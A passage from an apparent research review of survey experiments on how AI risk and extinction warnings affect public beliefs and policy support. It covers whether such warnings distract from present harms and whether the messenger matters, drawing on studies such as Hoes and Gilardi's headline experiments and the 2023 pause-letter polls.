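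Other randomized tests of catastrophe wording are too small to support firm conclusions. Wilson's four texts had only about 20 randomly assigned readers each. Two experiments on framing superintelligence governance had 39 and 40 participants. With 40 participants split into two equal groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. That is more than twice the risk article's effect on support for development.

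Larger projects have mostly studied other harms. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three experiments with 7,867 US adults. The institute, a nonprofit that researches communication, ran them between July 2022 and March 2023, and every message was about bias. A registered trial from June 2026, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, uses videos and includes an index of support for AI regulation, but its other questions concern jobs, income and inequality. Hoes and Gilardi did use headlines about extinction, which are much shorter than articles, and offered respondents a petition on responsible AI. None of these experiments measures views on regulation or a pause after giving a large sample a detailed extinction warning.

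The way a study describes AI may affect its control group. In FrameWorks' pilot survey, 21% of the 250 people who read a definition of AI as a process for finding patterns in data said their understanding had changed, and the two best definitions made people less likely to think of AI as conscious. Bingaman and colleagues told all participants, including the control group, that AI is "sometimes referred to as computers being able to think for themselves". This may have made the control group a little uneasy, which would make the warning's effect look smaller than it is.

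### Beliefs about AI and support for policy

The largest experiment on AI messages and policy is about jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Randomly assigned groups read different versions of a three-paragraph statement attributed to an invented politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician promised to promote AI, and in the balanced version, to do both.

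In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, or about 0.14 SD, and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement had a larger effect on the reasons people gave, raising the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points. It also included a promise of a remedy, which may account for some of the added demand for intervention.

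The pattern weakened further when people chose specific policies. All three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similarly small amounts, so the pessimistic one probably just reminded people of the subject. The exception was taxing robots, which got clearly more support after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3% did. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered stated willingness to sign by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI shifts preferences but discourages participation.

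A warning should change policy support less than it changes beliefs, partly because it affects policy support only indirectly, through beliefs. Suppose, as an invented example, that concern about AI and support for regulation have a correlation of 0.3, entirely because concern increases support. A warning that raises concern by 0.38 SD would then raise support for regulation by 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.11 SD, about what the Georgia State researchers observed. A large effect on beliefs and a small effect on policy support can therefore both be real.

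Beliefs about AI risk may also affect people's preferences about the goal of regulation more than its form. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between regulatory packages that differed in their objective (safety or innovation), mode and level. People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity had a much stronger preference for safety, but differed less from others on mode and level. The study did not randomly assign views on risk, so it does not show that a warning would produce the same preferences. But it suggests that a survey with one general question about regulation could miss part of a warning's effect.

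Another reason is that support for regulation is already high. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely US voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, so a warning could add at most 14 points. Support for government oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on how the question described it. That 19-point range is almost three times the effect of Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement, although the descriptions also differed in substance, and the lowest figure was for national-security testing. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI and the environment reduced support for regulation.

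### Length, detail and the harm named

| Experiment | Warning | Harm | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues, 2020 | One sentence | End of humanity, with other dangers | Support for AI | −0.10 SD, not significant |
| Georgia State, 2024 | 405 words | Everyday harms | Support for development | about −0.38 SD |
| Georgia State, 2024 | 405 words | Everyday harms | Support for regulation | about +0.12 SD |
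| Battiston and colleagues, 2024 | Three paragraphs | Job losses | Demand for intervention | about +0.14 SD |

The experiments differ in length, harm, year and outcome all at once, so we can't conclude from these figures that long texts work better than short ones, or that warnings about everyday harms work better than warnings about extinction. The same problem prevents a comparison of the 2023 and 2026 open letters.

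Length can't be the whole explanation, because the benefits article was slightly longer than the risk article but moved expectations half as far and support for development about a third as far. Bad news about AI may have more effect than good news, and Battiston and colleagues' results tend to suggest the same. Bingaman and colleagues attributed their small effects partly to their short text, but also pointed to nanotechnology research in which messages about specific risks to individuals had more effect than messages about broad risks. Similarly, Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment in which workers who watched a language model do the main task of their own occupation changed their views on an automation tax and AI regulation, but not on ordinary redistribution.

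The size of the effect may depend as much on the questions as on the text. The Georgia State article argued that AI would harm jobs, health care, public safety and education, and it had its largest effect on questions about those topics. Readers only had to remember the article to give a gloomier answer. Bingaman and colleagues warned of the end of humanity and then asked about research funding, so readers had to work out what the warning implied for funding. They might have found a larger effect if they had asked how likely AI was to end humanity.

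An experiment could separate the effect of a warning's length from the effect of the harm it describes by using four texts: a sentence and a 400-word article on extinction, and the same pair on everyday harms. All readers would then answer the same questions about risk and regulation. To have an 80% chance of detecting that detail helps an extinction warning 0.12 SD more than it helps a warning about everyday harms, researchers would need about 2,200 readers per text, or 8,700 in all, which is fewer than Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

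## Whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers object to extinction warnings because they think the warnings distract from harm that AI already does. The best test of this claim is three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi. Headlines about extinction made readers rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them take present harms less seriously. The results suggest that such headlines are unlikely to distract individual readers much, at least straight after reading. They can't show whether the warnings distract legislators, journalists and funders, which is what many of the critics fear.

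### What the critics claim

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that the real threat of AI is harms such as wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing and health care. They accused corporate AI laboratories of publishing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They dismissed the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023 as toothless, and complained that these hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real harms. Bender later made much the same argument to the BBC, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

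The editors of Nature made a similar argument in 2023. The philosopher Huw Price quotes them in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) as calling the warnings "a magician's sleight of hand". The editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. According to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists also blamed reporters for inviting the predictions. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gave the most explicit account of how distraction might work. It argued that people and institutions have limited attention, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

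Most of these claims are about regulators and public debate. A survey experiment can test one possible way that extinction warnings shift attention away from present harms, in which people who read about extinction take present harms less seriously and then put less pressure on politicians to deal with them. Regulators could also lose interest in present harms for other reasons, such as lobbying, while the public stayed just as concerned.

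The usual reply is that people can worry about both present harms and extinction. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that people should discuss both, and that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Price also thinks that sensible regulation has to cover both. He adds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. On that view, some loss of attention to present harms might be worth accepting. Hanna and Bender regard extinction as a fantasy, so for them any attention it receives is wasted. The two sides could therefore agree on how much extinction warnings distract people from present harms and still disagree about whether that matters.

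The weighted-sum model of attitudes, introduced above with framing theory, allows for either outcome. The weights add up to 1, so a reader who gives more weight to extinction must give less to something else. That could be a present harm, such as biased hiring software, or it could be AI's medical benefits, which would leave the weight on present harms unchanged. The warning could also change the ratings, since someone who becomes convinced that AI is powerful enough to end humanity has some reason to think it powerful enough to take jobs or mislead voters.

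### Three experiments in 2024

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample by ideology and gender, but drew every participant from Prolific's opt-in panel. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

Each participant outside the control group read five headlines with their opening text. Depending on the group, all five were about existential threats, immediate risks or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in tone or political slant.

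Their article focuses on three measures. Participants rated how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, a given problem (capability), the chance that it would happen within ten years (likelihood), and how significant it would be if it did (impact). In February and May, each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about extinction risks, one about present harms and one about benefits. In June, participants rated all the statements. Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, which shows which answers tend to rise and fall together. Answers about extinction formed a separate cluster from answers about present harms, so the questions measured more than a general fear of AI.

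The headlines did have an effect on beliefs about extinction, which matters because a message that readers ignored could hardly have distracted them. On a five-point scale, AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points in February (adjusted p below 0.005) and by 0.25 in June (adjusted p = 0.01). The effects of the same headlines on views of present harms were smaller and less consistent:

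| Experiment | Measure | Scale | Effect on rating of present harms | Adjusted p | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | +0.05 to +0.31 |
| June | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 | +0.02 to +0.22 |
| June | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 | −0.11 to +0.39 |
| May | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 | +0.03 to +0.69 |
| June | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 | −0.18 to +0.32 |
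| May | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 | −0.71 to −0.13 |
| June | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 | −0.18 to +0.40 |

(The intervals are approximate arithmetic from the rounded effects and the p-values before adjustment. Where Hoes and Gilardi give that p-value as 0.00, the table shows the widest interval that fits.)

Six of the seven effects are positive, though four of them come from the June experiment and so are not independent evidence. Only the February result remains statistically significant after adjustment. In that experiment, extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause present harms about two-thirds as much as its perceived capability to cause existential harm, as the adding-up reply predicts. However, the comparison group read no headlines, so part of the rise may come simply from reading about AI.

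Only the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of present harms in May suggests distraction. This could be a contrast effect, since biased software or lost jobs may seem less significant after reading about the end of humanity. The same participants, if anything, rated present harms as more likely, so the headlines may have made these harms seem both more probable and less serious.

The fall did not recur in June, when perceived impact rose by a statistically insignificant 0.11 points. But the two experiments differed. Half the May sample was British, and each May participant rated only one statement about present harms. If the true effect were the same both times, chance would produce a gap as large as the 0.53 points between the results no more than about once in 90 repetitions. So the differences in sample or questions may have mattered, or at least one of the results may have been unusual.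 Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers can check whether the British participants account for the fall.

### How large a distraction the results rule out

The article's title states that extinction narratives do not distract from AI's immediate harms. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi claim more cautiously that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. The difference is important because even a study this large can miss a small effect, so the confidence interval matters more here than the lack of a significant result.

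The main text gives no interval for the June result on impact, but the effect and its p-value are enough to work out an approximate one. A two-sided p-value of 0.45 means that the effect is about 0.755 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore 0.11 / 0.755, or about 0.146 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 = about −0.18 to +0.40

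This interval is approximate, since rounding in the published figures could move either end by about 0.02. It suggests that extinction headlines might have lowered the perceived impact of present harms by up to 0.18 points on a 10-point scale, but probably not by more. If answers had an SD of 2.5 points, as in the invented example earlier, a 0.18-point drop would be 0.07 SD, about a fifth of the effect that the Georgia State risk article had on support for developing AI. The June intervals for likelihood and capability also exclude larger falls.

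A reader who gives the May result equal weight can rule out less, because the two effects on impact then average to a fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.05. That interval still excludes a dramatic loss of concern, but it includes falls that critics might reasonably care about.

Adjusting for multiple tests is usually a safeguard, but it makes every effect harder to establish, which helps researchers who want to conclude that an effect is absent. The fall in May had a p-value below 0.005 before adjustment and 0.051 after it, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. The failure to repeat the result in June is a better reason to doubt it than the adjusted p-value.

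An equivalence test would deal with this problem. Researchers decide in advance what size of fall would be too small to matter, then check whether their interval excludes any larger fall. Judging by the intervals above, all three June measures on the 10-point scale would pass with a limit of 0.2 points, but none would with a limit of 0.1. The choice of limit depends on what people think is at stake, so it would help if critics and defenders of extinction warnings agreed on one before the next experiment.

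It is also hard to say what a change of 0.42 points on the impact question means for concern. In June, participants rated the potential impact of existential risks about as highly as that of immediate risks and of benefits. Anyone who took the question literally would presumably have rated human extinction well above biased software. Perhaps many ratings were already near the top of the scale, or people took "significant" to mean something like "relevant to me".

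Hoes and Gilardi infer concern from ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, rather than by asking people how worried they are. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi emphasises that respondents were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. This fits the low ranking of extinction messages in other research and the argument of Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised people for long. But it is little evidence on whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms, because someone can worry more about job losses than about extinction and still worry less about job losses than they would have without the warning.

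### Repetition and forced choices

Participants read five headlines once. Distraction, if it happens, may take months of coverage in which one subject repeatedly displaces another on the front page, and a single reading could miss it. A single reading could also exaggerate the opposite effect, if the first few headlines about AI make every AI risk more vivid and later ones do not.

Participants could also raise their ratings of every harm at once, whereas a legislator with time for one hearing or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people in the first two experiments to rank outcomes by impact, but their article focuses on the ratings, and ranking harms is still easier than deciding which ones to neglect.

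Researchers could make the choice more realistic by asking people to divide 100 points of public money between problems. If every option were an AI harm, any points that a warning added to extinction would have to come from present harms, so any increase for extinction would look like distraction. Adding an option unrelated to AI, such as road safety, would avoid this. Suppose a warning raised the share for extinction from 10 points to 20, while present harms fell from 40 to 38 and road safety from 50 to 42. Eight of the 10 points added to extinction would then have come from road safety, and the total for AI harms would have risen from 50 to 58.

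### Newsrooms, legislators and funders

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, similarly distinguishes between individuals and institutions. It says the Zurich experiments count against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The evidence on institutions is observational, so it can show where attention went but not where it would have gone without extinction warnings.

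For newsrooms, the best figures come from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to find and classify the negative effects of AI that each one described. Of the 16,312 articles that described at least one:

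- 50.6% covered societal risks, such as job losses and political deception;
- 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination;
- 14.2% covered cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI;
- 8.3% covered unsafe content;
- 7.2% covered existential risks;
- 1.9% covered environmental risks.

Extinction and loss of control therefore took up a small share of coverage, in a period that included the pause letter and the extinction statement. The shares add up to about 115% because some articles covered several kinds of risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%).

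These figures make it hard to argue that extinction has crowded everything else out of the news, but they have limits. A front-page story about extinction counts the same as a passing mention. The figures combine nearly three years of news, so they do not show whether coverage of discrimination fell when the extinction statement came out. Allaham and colleagues also could not collect most of the articles they had identified, because of paywalls and missing pages. When they checked GPT-4o's classification of 1,060 effects against their own, about 15% were in a plainly wrong category, so a share as small as 7% is only a rough estimate.

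*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly reports that journalists emphasize tangible social harms more than researchers do. Misinformation, for example, ranked seventh among the risks in a large collection of academic papers but was more prominent in the news.

On legislation, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, made the most systematic attempt to assess the critics' case. They broke it down into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write laws for future AI. For each effect they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present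 harms. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.)

They found little support for the argument. They consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation for the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses.

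This evidence shows that politicians did not abandon present harms. A supporter of the distraction hypothesis could accept this and still argue that politicians would have done more about those harms if nobody had talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased and toxic material from training data may be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but do little to prevent extinction.

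Institutions also appear to be paying more attention to existential risk. The British government organised an international summit on the subject in 2023, and the California legislature passed the bill that Newsom vetoed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also cites the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received. But Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, donated that money in cryptocurrency in 2021, so the warnings of 2023 cannot have diverted it from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues consider the summit's emphasis normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits deal with global warming before local air pollution. They also point out that AI ethics organisations have continued to receive funding, but nobody knows how much those organisations would have received if donors had heard less about extinction.

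Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared the risks in reports by 18 AI committees in US states with an established list drawn from research. The committees often left out broader concerns about AI's effects on society that researchers in human–computer interaction emphasise, which is the kind of gap that critics worry about. The study did not test whether this was because talk of extinction drew attention away from those concerns or for some other reason. For example, the committees might never have consulted the people who study them.

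### The finite pool of worry

Climate researchers have tested a very similar idea, the finite pool of worry hypothesis. It holds that people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The COVID-19 pandemic was an unusual chance to test this, because a new and frightening threat appeared everywhere at about the same time.

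In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants still considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. Like the before-and-after studies of AI warnings, the survey had no comparison group, so the pandemic might have prevented a rise in climate concern over those 14 months.

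Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, distinguished worry from attention. As people paid more attention to COVID-19, they paid less to climate change, but they did not worry less about climate change. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited. One co-author was Elke Weber, whose work on the finite pool of worry other researchers had used to interpret the pandemic.

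Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh used Twitter data for 2019 to 2021 and reached a different conclusion. According to *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, people tweeted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, even though more people were using Twitter and, in 2021, traditional media were covering climate change more. Smirnov and Hsieh took this as support for the finite pool of worry hypothesis, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*. But the number of tweets mainly measures attention, so their main finding is compatible with that of Sisco and colleagues. The remaining tweets also expressed less fear and anger. That is more direct evidence about worry, though the people who stopped posting may have been the ones who were still worried. Other evidence is mixed too. According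 to *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, some researchers have found that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts.

The distinction between worry and attention helps explain the dispute over AI. Hoes and Gilardi asked people for their beliefs about each harm and found little sign that concern about one reduces concern about another. Critics such as Hanna and Bender are mostly concerned with how regulators and journalists spend their time. If the pattern from the pandemic holds for AI, both could be right, because people who read about extinction may report just as much concern about bias while editors and legislators devote less time to it.

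The comparison is imperfect in two ways. COVID-19 changed almost everyone's daily life, so it was a far more severe test than reading five headlines. And a pandemic has little to do with climate change, whereas extinction and bias are both possible effects of AI. A journalist writing about one can easily mention the other, and a law that requires companies to test their models might deal with both. So concerns about AI's different harms have more reason to rise together than concerns about COVID-19 and climate change did.

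The developers' warnings of 2026 could provide a similar natural experiment. Researchers would need people who had answered questions about bias, misinformation and job losses before the staff letter of 28 July. They could ask the same people again and compare any change in worry with changes in the number of news stories and legislative hearings on those subjects.

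## Randomized experiments on who gives the warning

No published experiment appears to have tested the same extinction warning attributed to different people. Nor does anyone seem to have compared a developer's warning with the same warning from a scientist, a politician or a former employee.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment on AI's energy use, another on policies unrelated to AI, and a small test of different wordings for a poll question about the 2023 pause letter. Changing the messenger made little measurable difference in any of them. But the messengers in the two full experiments had no obvious stake in the subject, and a developer's warning is unusual because the developer does have a stake in AI.

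### Scientists and journalists on AI's energy use

Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 2,142 Americans from Prolific to five groups of about 430. The control group read nothing, and each of the others read one paragraph. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The other two read a warning that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does.

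Each paragraph had two versions with almost identical wording. One credited the figures to a scientist or a scientific study and linked to a journal. The other credited them to "a recent news article" and linked to a news site. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each version moved the average answer from that of the control group:

| Outcome | Warning, scientist | Warning, news | Good news, scientist | Good news, news |
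|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will affect the environment positively | −28.4 | −30.4 | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI will affect humanity positively | −10.1 | −10.9 | −0.7 | +4.3 |
| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +7.6 | +3.3 | −2.5 | −6.0 |
| Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | −4.5 | −8.1 | +14.5 | +16.4 |
| Expected future use of chatbots | −9.4 | −9.2 | −1.8 | +0.8 |

The two warnings together lowered expectations of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, or about half a standard deviation, while the choice of messenger changed that effect by only 2 points. The warnings had a smaller effect on policy views. Support for stricter rules was 9.7 points (about 0.19 SD) higher after a warning than after good news, and 5.4 points higher than after reading nothing. The 5.4-point difference is significant on the one-sided test that Brodeur and colleagues had preregistered (p =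 0.027) but just misses the usual two-sided threshold.

In the row on stricter rules, the scientist's warning raised support significantly and the journalist's did not, but a messenger effect has to be judged by the difference between the two warnings. That difference is 4.3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +11 (estimated from the published standard errors), so chance could easily have produced it. The interval also includes differences larger than the warnings' whole effect on support for regulation, so the experiment can't rule out that a scientist's warning raises support for policy more than a journalist's. On subsidies, the news version had the larger effect, so the scientist had no consistent advantage.

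Brodeur and colleagues found a significant difference between messengers on only one outcome. Good news from a scientist made people about 9 points keener on an AI-enabled fridge than the same news from a journalist (p = 0.036). With 14 outcomes and two kinds of message, there were 28 possible comparisons between scientist and journalist, and luck alone would be expected to make one or two of them significant. (A sentence in the paper's discussion states that the messenger "generally did impact" the effects. It contradicts the abstract and the results, and is probably missing a "not".)

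The lack of a difference is surprising because participants trusted scientists much more than news media. Before reading anything, the control group rated their trust in scientists at an average of 74 out of 100 and their trust in news media at 47. One possible reason is that the scientist had no name or university and the news version gave the same precise figures, so readers may have assumed that a scientist had calculated them. The researchers had planned to check whether people who trust scientists more respond more to the scientist's version, but left this for future work. The near-zero average could result from opposite reactions cancelling out between people who trust scientists and people who don't.

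They expected a small messenger effect, partly because an earlier experiment on home heating had found that wording mattered but the messenger did not. They chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD between any two groups. That difference is larger than the effect most AI messages have had on policy views, so they could easily have missed a realistic difference between messengers.

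Telling readers that scientists agree is another way to use scientists as messengers. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* reports two preregistered experiments in which such messages made people perceive more agreement among scientists. That perception was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI, more hope and more support for AI research. The effect on support was indirect, and the evidence for it is weaker than it would be for a direct effect because the researchers randomized the message but not the perception of agreement. The messages were also favourable to AI, so a campaigner can't assume that a claim of agreement about danger would work as well, particularly since an appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments in AI Impacts' polls.

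### Human experts, AI models and unsigned messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested a sharper contrast between messengers, AI and human. In July 2024 they recruited Americans from Prolific, 1,601 of whom passed an attention check. Each participant rated their support for one of four policies from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it and rated their support again. The policies were research on geoengineering, importing prescription drugs, paying college athletes and making social media platforms liable for content. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that the author was an expert AI model, that it was a human policy expert, or nothing about the author.

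Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. Every group read a message, so this is a before-and-after change and probably includes some demand effect. The randomized comparison between labels does not have this weakness.

The AI label lowered the gain by 1.04 points compared with the human label (95% interval −2.89 to +0.80), but changed it by only 0.11 points compared with no label. Together these figures imply that naming a human expert added a little over 1 point to an unlabeled message, with an interval of roughly −0.7 to +3. An expert's name could therefore account for nearly a third of the total change, which would be useful to a campaigner, or it could do slight harm.

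In the AI group, 94.6% of participants believed the stated authorship, as did 89.3% of those told that a human expert had written the text. When Gallegos and colleagues dropped the people who did not believe it, the disadvantage of the AI label grew to 1.82 points (p = 0.063). But this removed 74 people from one group and 29 from the other, so the remaining groups may no longer have been alike. The label mattered more to older participants, who moved about 3 points less when they thought an AI had written the message.

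Three choices made the label less likely to matter than it would in a real dispute over AI. The researchers picked policies on which few people have firm opinions, partly so that the messages would have room to persuade. They told GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsement, so readers saw authorities cited in the text whatever the label. Both labels described the author as an expert, and neither described someone who would make money if the policy passed.

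Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, factual writing may be credible regardless of its source, and that the credibility of a personal or emotional message might depend more on who wrote it. If so, the messenger would matter more for an essay about a researcher's fears than for a list of test results. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) also reports a null result for labels, in this case for a model's apparent country of origin.

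Other researchers have found that labels do matter, but they mostly asked a different question. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which people rated an argument as less persuasive when it was labeled as coming from an "AI expert" rather than a human expert. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a much larger study by Hoogeveen and colleagues asked 10,195 people in 24 countries to rate the credibility of obscure, profound-sounding statements. The average rating was 4.34 out of 7 when the statements were attributed to a scientist and 3.69 when they were attributed to a spiritual leader.

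These participants judged a message or its author, while participants in the other two experiments gave their own opinions on the subject, which hardly varied with the messenger. Someone can think less of a speaker and still be persuaded. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* treats credibility ratings as a factor that can help persuasion, not as proof of it. So a poll in which people trust scientists more than company heads on AI does not show that a scientist's warning would persuade more people.

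### The polls on a six-month pause

The 2023 pause letter provides the only comparison involving a real AI warning and its signers. YouGov's poll of 3 April 2023 told everyone that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, and 69% supported a pause. Later that month, Elsey and Moss (2023), of the think tank Rethink Priorities, found only 51% support in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*. They had tried to make the question more neutral by mentioning that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed.

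An endorsement effect would explain the 18-point gap, since hearing that a thousand leaders want a pause gives people much more reason to support one than hearing that leaders are divided. But the polls also used different panels and took place at least 11 days apart, while the letter was dropping out of the news. Rethink Priorities recruited its 2,444 respondents through Prolific and adjusted the results to match the US population. It also let people choose a neutral answer, and 20% did.

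The neutral option can't account for the whole gap between the polls. If it had only attracted people with weak opinions, both support and opposition should have fallen, but opposition was 25%, compared with 13% in YouGov's poll. Among people who took a side, 84% supported a pause in YouGov's poll and 67% in the other.

The first poll had no random comparison, but a few days later, between 7 and 11 April, YouGov surveyed another 1,000 people and randomly gave each of them one of three versions of the question. The first asked only whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The second repeated the original wording, which mentioned the thousand leaders and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research.

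| Poll, April 2023 | Who the question mentioned | Support | Oppose | Support among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Over 1,000 leaders in favour | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Nobody | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Over 1,000 leaders in favour | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Leaders in favour, critics against | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, later in April | Some leaders in favour, others against | 51% | 25% | 67% |

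Mentioning the leaders added 4 points, while mentioning the critics subtracted 1. YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect. But each version had only about 330 respondents, so the 95% interval for the 4-point difference runs from about −4 to +12. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take more than 2,000 people per version. Even if the 4-point effect were real, it couldn't be attributed to the messengers alone, because the wording that introduced the leaders also gave their reason for wanting a pause.

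The most useful comparison in the table is between the two polls with identical wording. Support fell from 69% in the first to 61% in the second, a difference about three times its standard error and so unlikely to be chance. The first poll took place closer to the letter's publication, covered all adults, and opened by asking how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. The second covered only adult citizens and asked about several possible causes of extinction before it mentioned a pause. Some mixture of timing, question order and sample therefore moved support by 8 points without any change to the endorsement. That accounts for nearly half of the gap between 69% and 51%, and it shows how easily the effects of survey design and timing can be mistaken for a messenger effect.

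The other 10 points remain unexplained, but part of the difference may be due to how the opponents were described. Elsey and Moss set "technology leaders" against "other technology leaders", whereas YouGov's opponents were unnamed "critics". People may discount an anonymous critic but take a disagreement among equals as a sign that nobody knows. That would be a real messenger effect, and one pollster could easily test for it by showing each version to a random half of the same sample.

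The polls also offer weak evidence against the idea that people respond best to messengers who resemble them. The best-known signatories of the pause letter were all men, but Elsey and Moss found that women supported a pause more than men did, and that men were about 1.5 times as likely to oppose it. The evidence is weak because women may have been more cautious about AI before they heard of the letter, and might have supported a pause even more if a woman had led the call for one.

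### Why a developer's warning might work better or worse

Psychologists have studied the messenger's motives since the 1950s. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students the same articles under the names of trusted or distrusted sources. One article, on whether atomic submarines were feasible, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The trusted sources changed far more opinions at first, but this advantage had disappeared a month later. Oppenheimer had both more relevant knowledge than Pravda and less reason to mislead Americans, so the experiment could not separate the effects of expertise and motive.

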